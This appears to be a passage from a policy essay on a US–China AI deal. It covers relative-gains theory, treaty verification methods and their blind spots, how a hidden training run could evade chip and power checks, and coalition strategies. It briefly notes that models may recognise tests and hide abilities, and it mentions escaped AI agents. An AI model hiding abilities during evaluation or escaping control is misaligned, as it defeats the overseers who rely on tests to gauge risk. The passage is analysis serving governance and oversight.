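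The political scientist Duncan Snidal showed in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that this obstacle is strongest between two states and weakens quickly as more states matter. A state with several rivals worries less about one partner gaining more, because the deal also strengthens it against the others. States that stay out may fall behind those that cooperate.

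Suppose that in the invented deal, A now compares its gain with its rivals' average gain, weighted by how much A worries about each rival. B still gains 15, and the other rivals gain nothing.

| Share of A's worry that concerns B | Weighted average gain of A's rivals | A refuses if *k* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 | 2 |
| 90% | 13.5 | 2.9 |
| 80% | 12 | 5 |
| 67% | 10 | No value of *k* |

Whether Snidal's result helps with AI therefore depends on how many rivals the two leaders think they have. By the UN Scientific Panel's figures, China has 60% of the large-cluster computing power outside the United States, and the United States has 88% of that outside China. If each side's worry matched those shares, relative gains would not stop Washington from accepting A's part in this deal, and Beijing would refuse only if *k* exceeded about 3.1. But Washington worries less about a data centre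 in Japan than about one in China. For frontier AI, both governments are probably close to the table's top row, where Snidal's result is little help.

The value of *k* can also vary with the subject. Robert Powell argued in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) that states worry about a rival's gains when the rival could turn them into a military threat. An alert about an escaped AI agent gives neither side much advantage, but a limit on models that find software flaws might favor one side. This helps explain why the two governments agreed on an incident channel first. Middle powers could reduce the obstacle in the other way, by building capabilities that both leaders need so that more countries matter.

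### What inspectors could check

Each government would also need to know that the other was not cheating. Inspectors would have to combine several kinds of evidence, none of which is enough alone.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Whether declared chips are where their owner says they are | Smuggled chips, and what any of the chips are doing |
| Visiting data centres | The size of a site and how its chips are connected | Undeclared sites and work at other times |
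| Measuring electricity | Large clusters and sudden changes in their use | Small clusters, and often the difference between training and serving users |
| Testing models on site | Dangerous abilities that a model displays | Abilities that it hides, and models the developer does not present |

Small errors in a chip count could be enough to hide a banned training run. Suppose a ban covered runs of more than 10²⁵ calculations, the level at which European Union law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. An H100 chip might do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second in training, so 10,000 of them would reach the limit in 29 days. A world register of ten million chips would miss that many if it lost track of one in every thousand.

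Such a cluster would also be hard to find by its electricity use. At the same power per chip as xAI's Colossus, 10,000 chips would need about 15 megawatts, as much as 12,500 households. A government could hide that inside an industrial site far more easily than it could hide Colossus. Chip counts and electricity records are therefore more likely to reveal an attempt to build the world's leading cluster than a secret breach of a low limit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty addresses this gap by covering any group of chips above the equivalent of 16 H100s. That would catch more violations, but it would bring ordinary universities and companies around the world under inspection.

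Inspectors could check the computations run on declared chips. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips regularly record a model's state during training. Inspectors would pick some of the records at random, repeat that part of the computation on a machine they trusted and see whether the results matched. If a developer had falsified 1% of the records, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. The method does not cover chips that inspectors do not know exist.

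*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for instance by protecting whistleblowers. A country trying to cheat would have to defeat several at once. However, many of the devices do not exist yet or have not faced determined attackers, and each side would have to trust that the other had not turned them into tools for spying or sabotage. China's suspicion of H200 chips tested in the United States suggests how hard it would be to build that trust.

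Better algorithms weaken a fixed limit on compute and also make cheating easier to hide. If training became twice as efficient every year, then after three years a cheat would need to hide only 1,250 chips for a month instead of 10,000.

Better algorithms may erode a limit on training more slowly when models are small. An earlier estimate held that algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested important innovations in small models and surveyed the rest, but these explained less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the improvement came from the change to transformers, the design behind current language models, and this gain grew with the size of the training run. A strict limit that kept models small might therefore last longer than the earlier estimate implies. A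 limit near the frontier would benefit less from this effect, and existing models could still improve through further training or better tools.

On-site testing avoids some of these problems because it examines the model directly. It is better at revealing a danger than at ruling one out, particularly when models can recognise a test. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. But it called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not sure that its own methods would detect a higher risk. A Chinese inspector would probably get less access than METR did and would have to convince a more suspicious audience.

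The two governments could start with what they can check reasonably well: declared clusters, large movements of chips and whether developers ran agreed tests. These checks could support a temporary limit on the largest training runs if each side thought it would detect a violation in time to resume its own work, but they would not support a permanent ban on superintelligence.

### Who should negotiate first

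The United States and China control most of what a deal would limit, and if they negotiated first, they could reach one with fewer objections to settle. Singer thinks the two leaders need to lay the foundation for a wider conversation. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a precedent. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated it among themselves and then opened it to others, and more than 100 countries joined. It benefited people everywhere by ending most nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but the leading powers went on testing underground, and France and China stayed out.

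A similar AI deal could lower the risk of disaster for third countries without requiring them to give up anything at first. It could fail because of a crisis over Taiwan or a dispute about chips, or it could succeed on terms that left other countries more dependent. Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed to ban the release of open weights above a certain capability and to refuse chips to any country without their approval. Terrorists would find powerful models harder to obtain, and fewer developers would join the race. However, a Kenyan hospital cut off by an American company could no longer download a new Chinese model instead, because both suppliers would follow the same rule.

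This outcome deserves attention because it fits the aim the two governments agree on most easily, which is keeping models away from non-state actors. Other countries might still prefer it to an unrestricted race if it reduced risk enough. They would have reason to ask for conditions before the leaders signed, such as access on published terms, notice before a suspension and an expiry date that forced the two governments to renegotiate.

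A broad treaty would give those countries a vote from the start. They could have it provide help with computing power and training, and require developers to report incidents to every affected state. But the United States and China might ignore it. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined. If negotiators weakened an AI treaty until Washington and Beijing accepted it, it might limit neither. A broad process is more promising for shared definitions and incident reports.

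The remaining possibility is a coalition that starts small and gives others reasons to join. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, began with 24 countries and the European Economic Community. Its members restricted trade in those chemicals with non-members, but gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help them. Every UN member has since joined. An AI coalition like this could give poorer members affordable access to AI and help with testing in return for adopting its safety rules.

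The ozone coalition included the United States, a leading producer, from the beginning. An AI coalition without either leader would have to threaten markets and suppliers that its own members depend on. If it included the United States but not China, China would probably see it as another exclusive group, and the coalition might speed up the race it was meant to slow. A coalition of middle powers is therefore a weak substitute for an agreement between the leaders, but it could prepare for one by developing inspection methods that neither controls.

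These efforts can proceed at the same time. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, which leaders of other large economies will also attend. Those leaders cannot impose a limit on frontier models there. They could, however, ask Trump and Xi to extend the incident channel to any country that an escaped AI agent reaches, and the United States and China would give up very little by agreeing.
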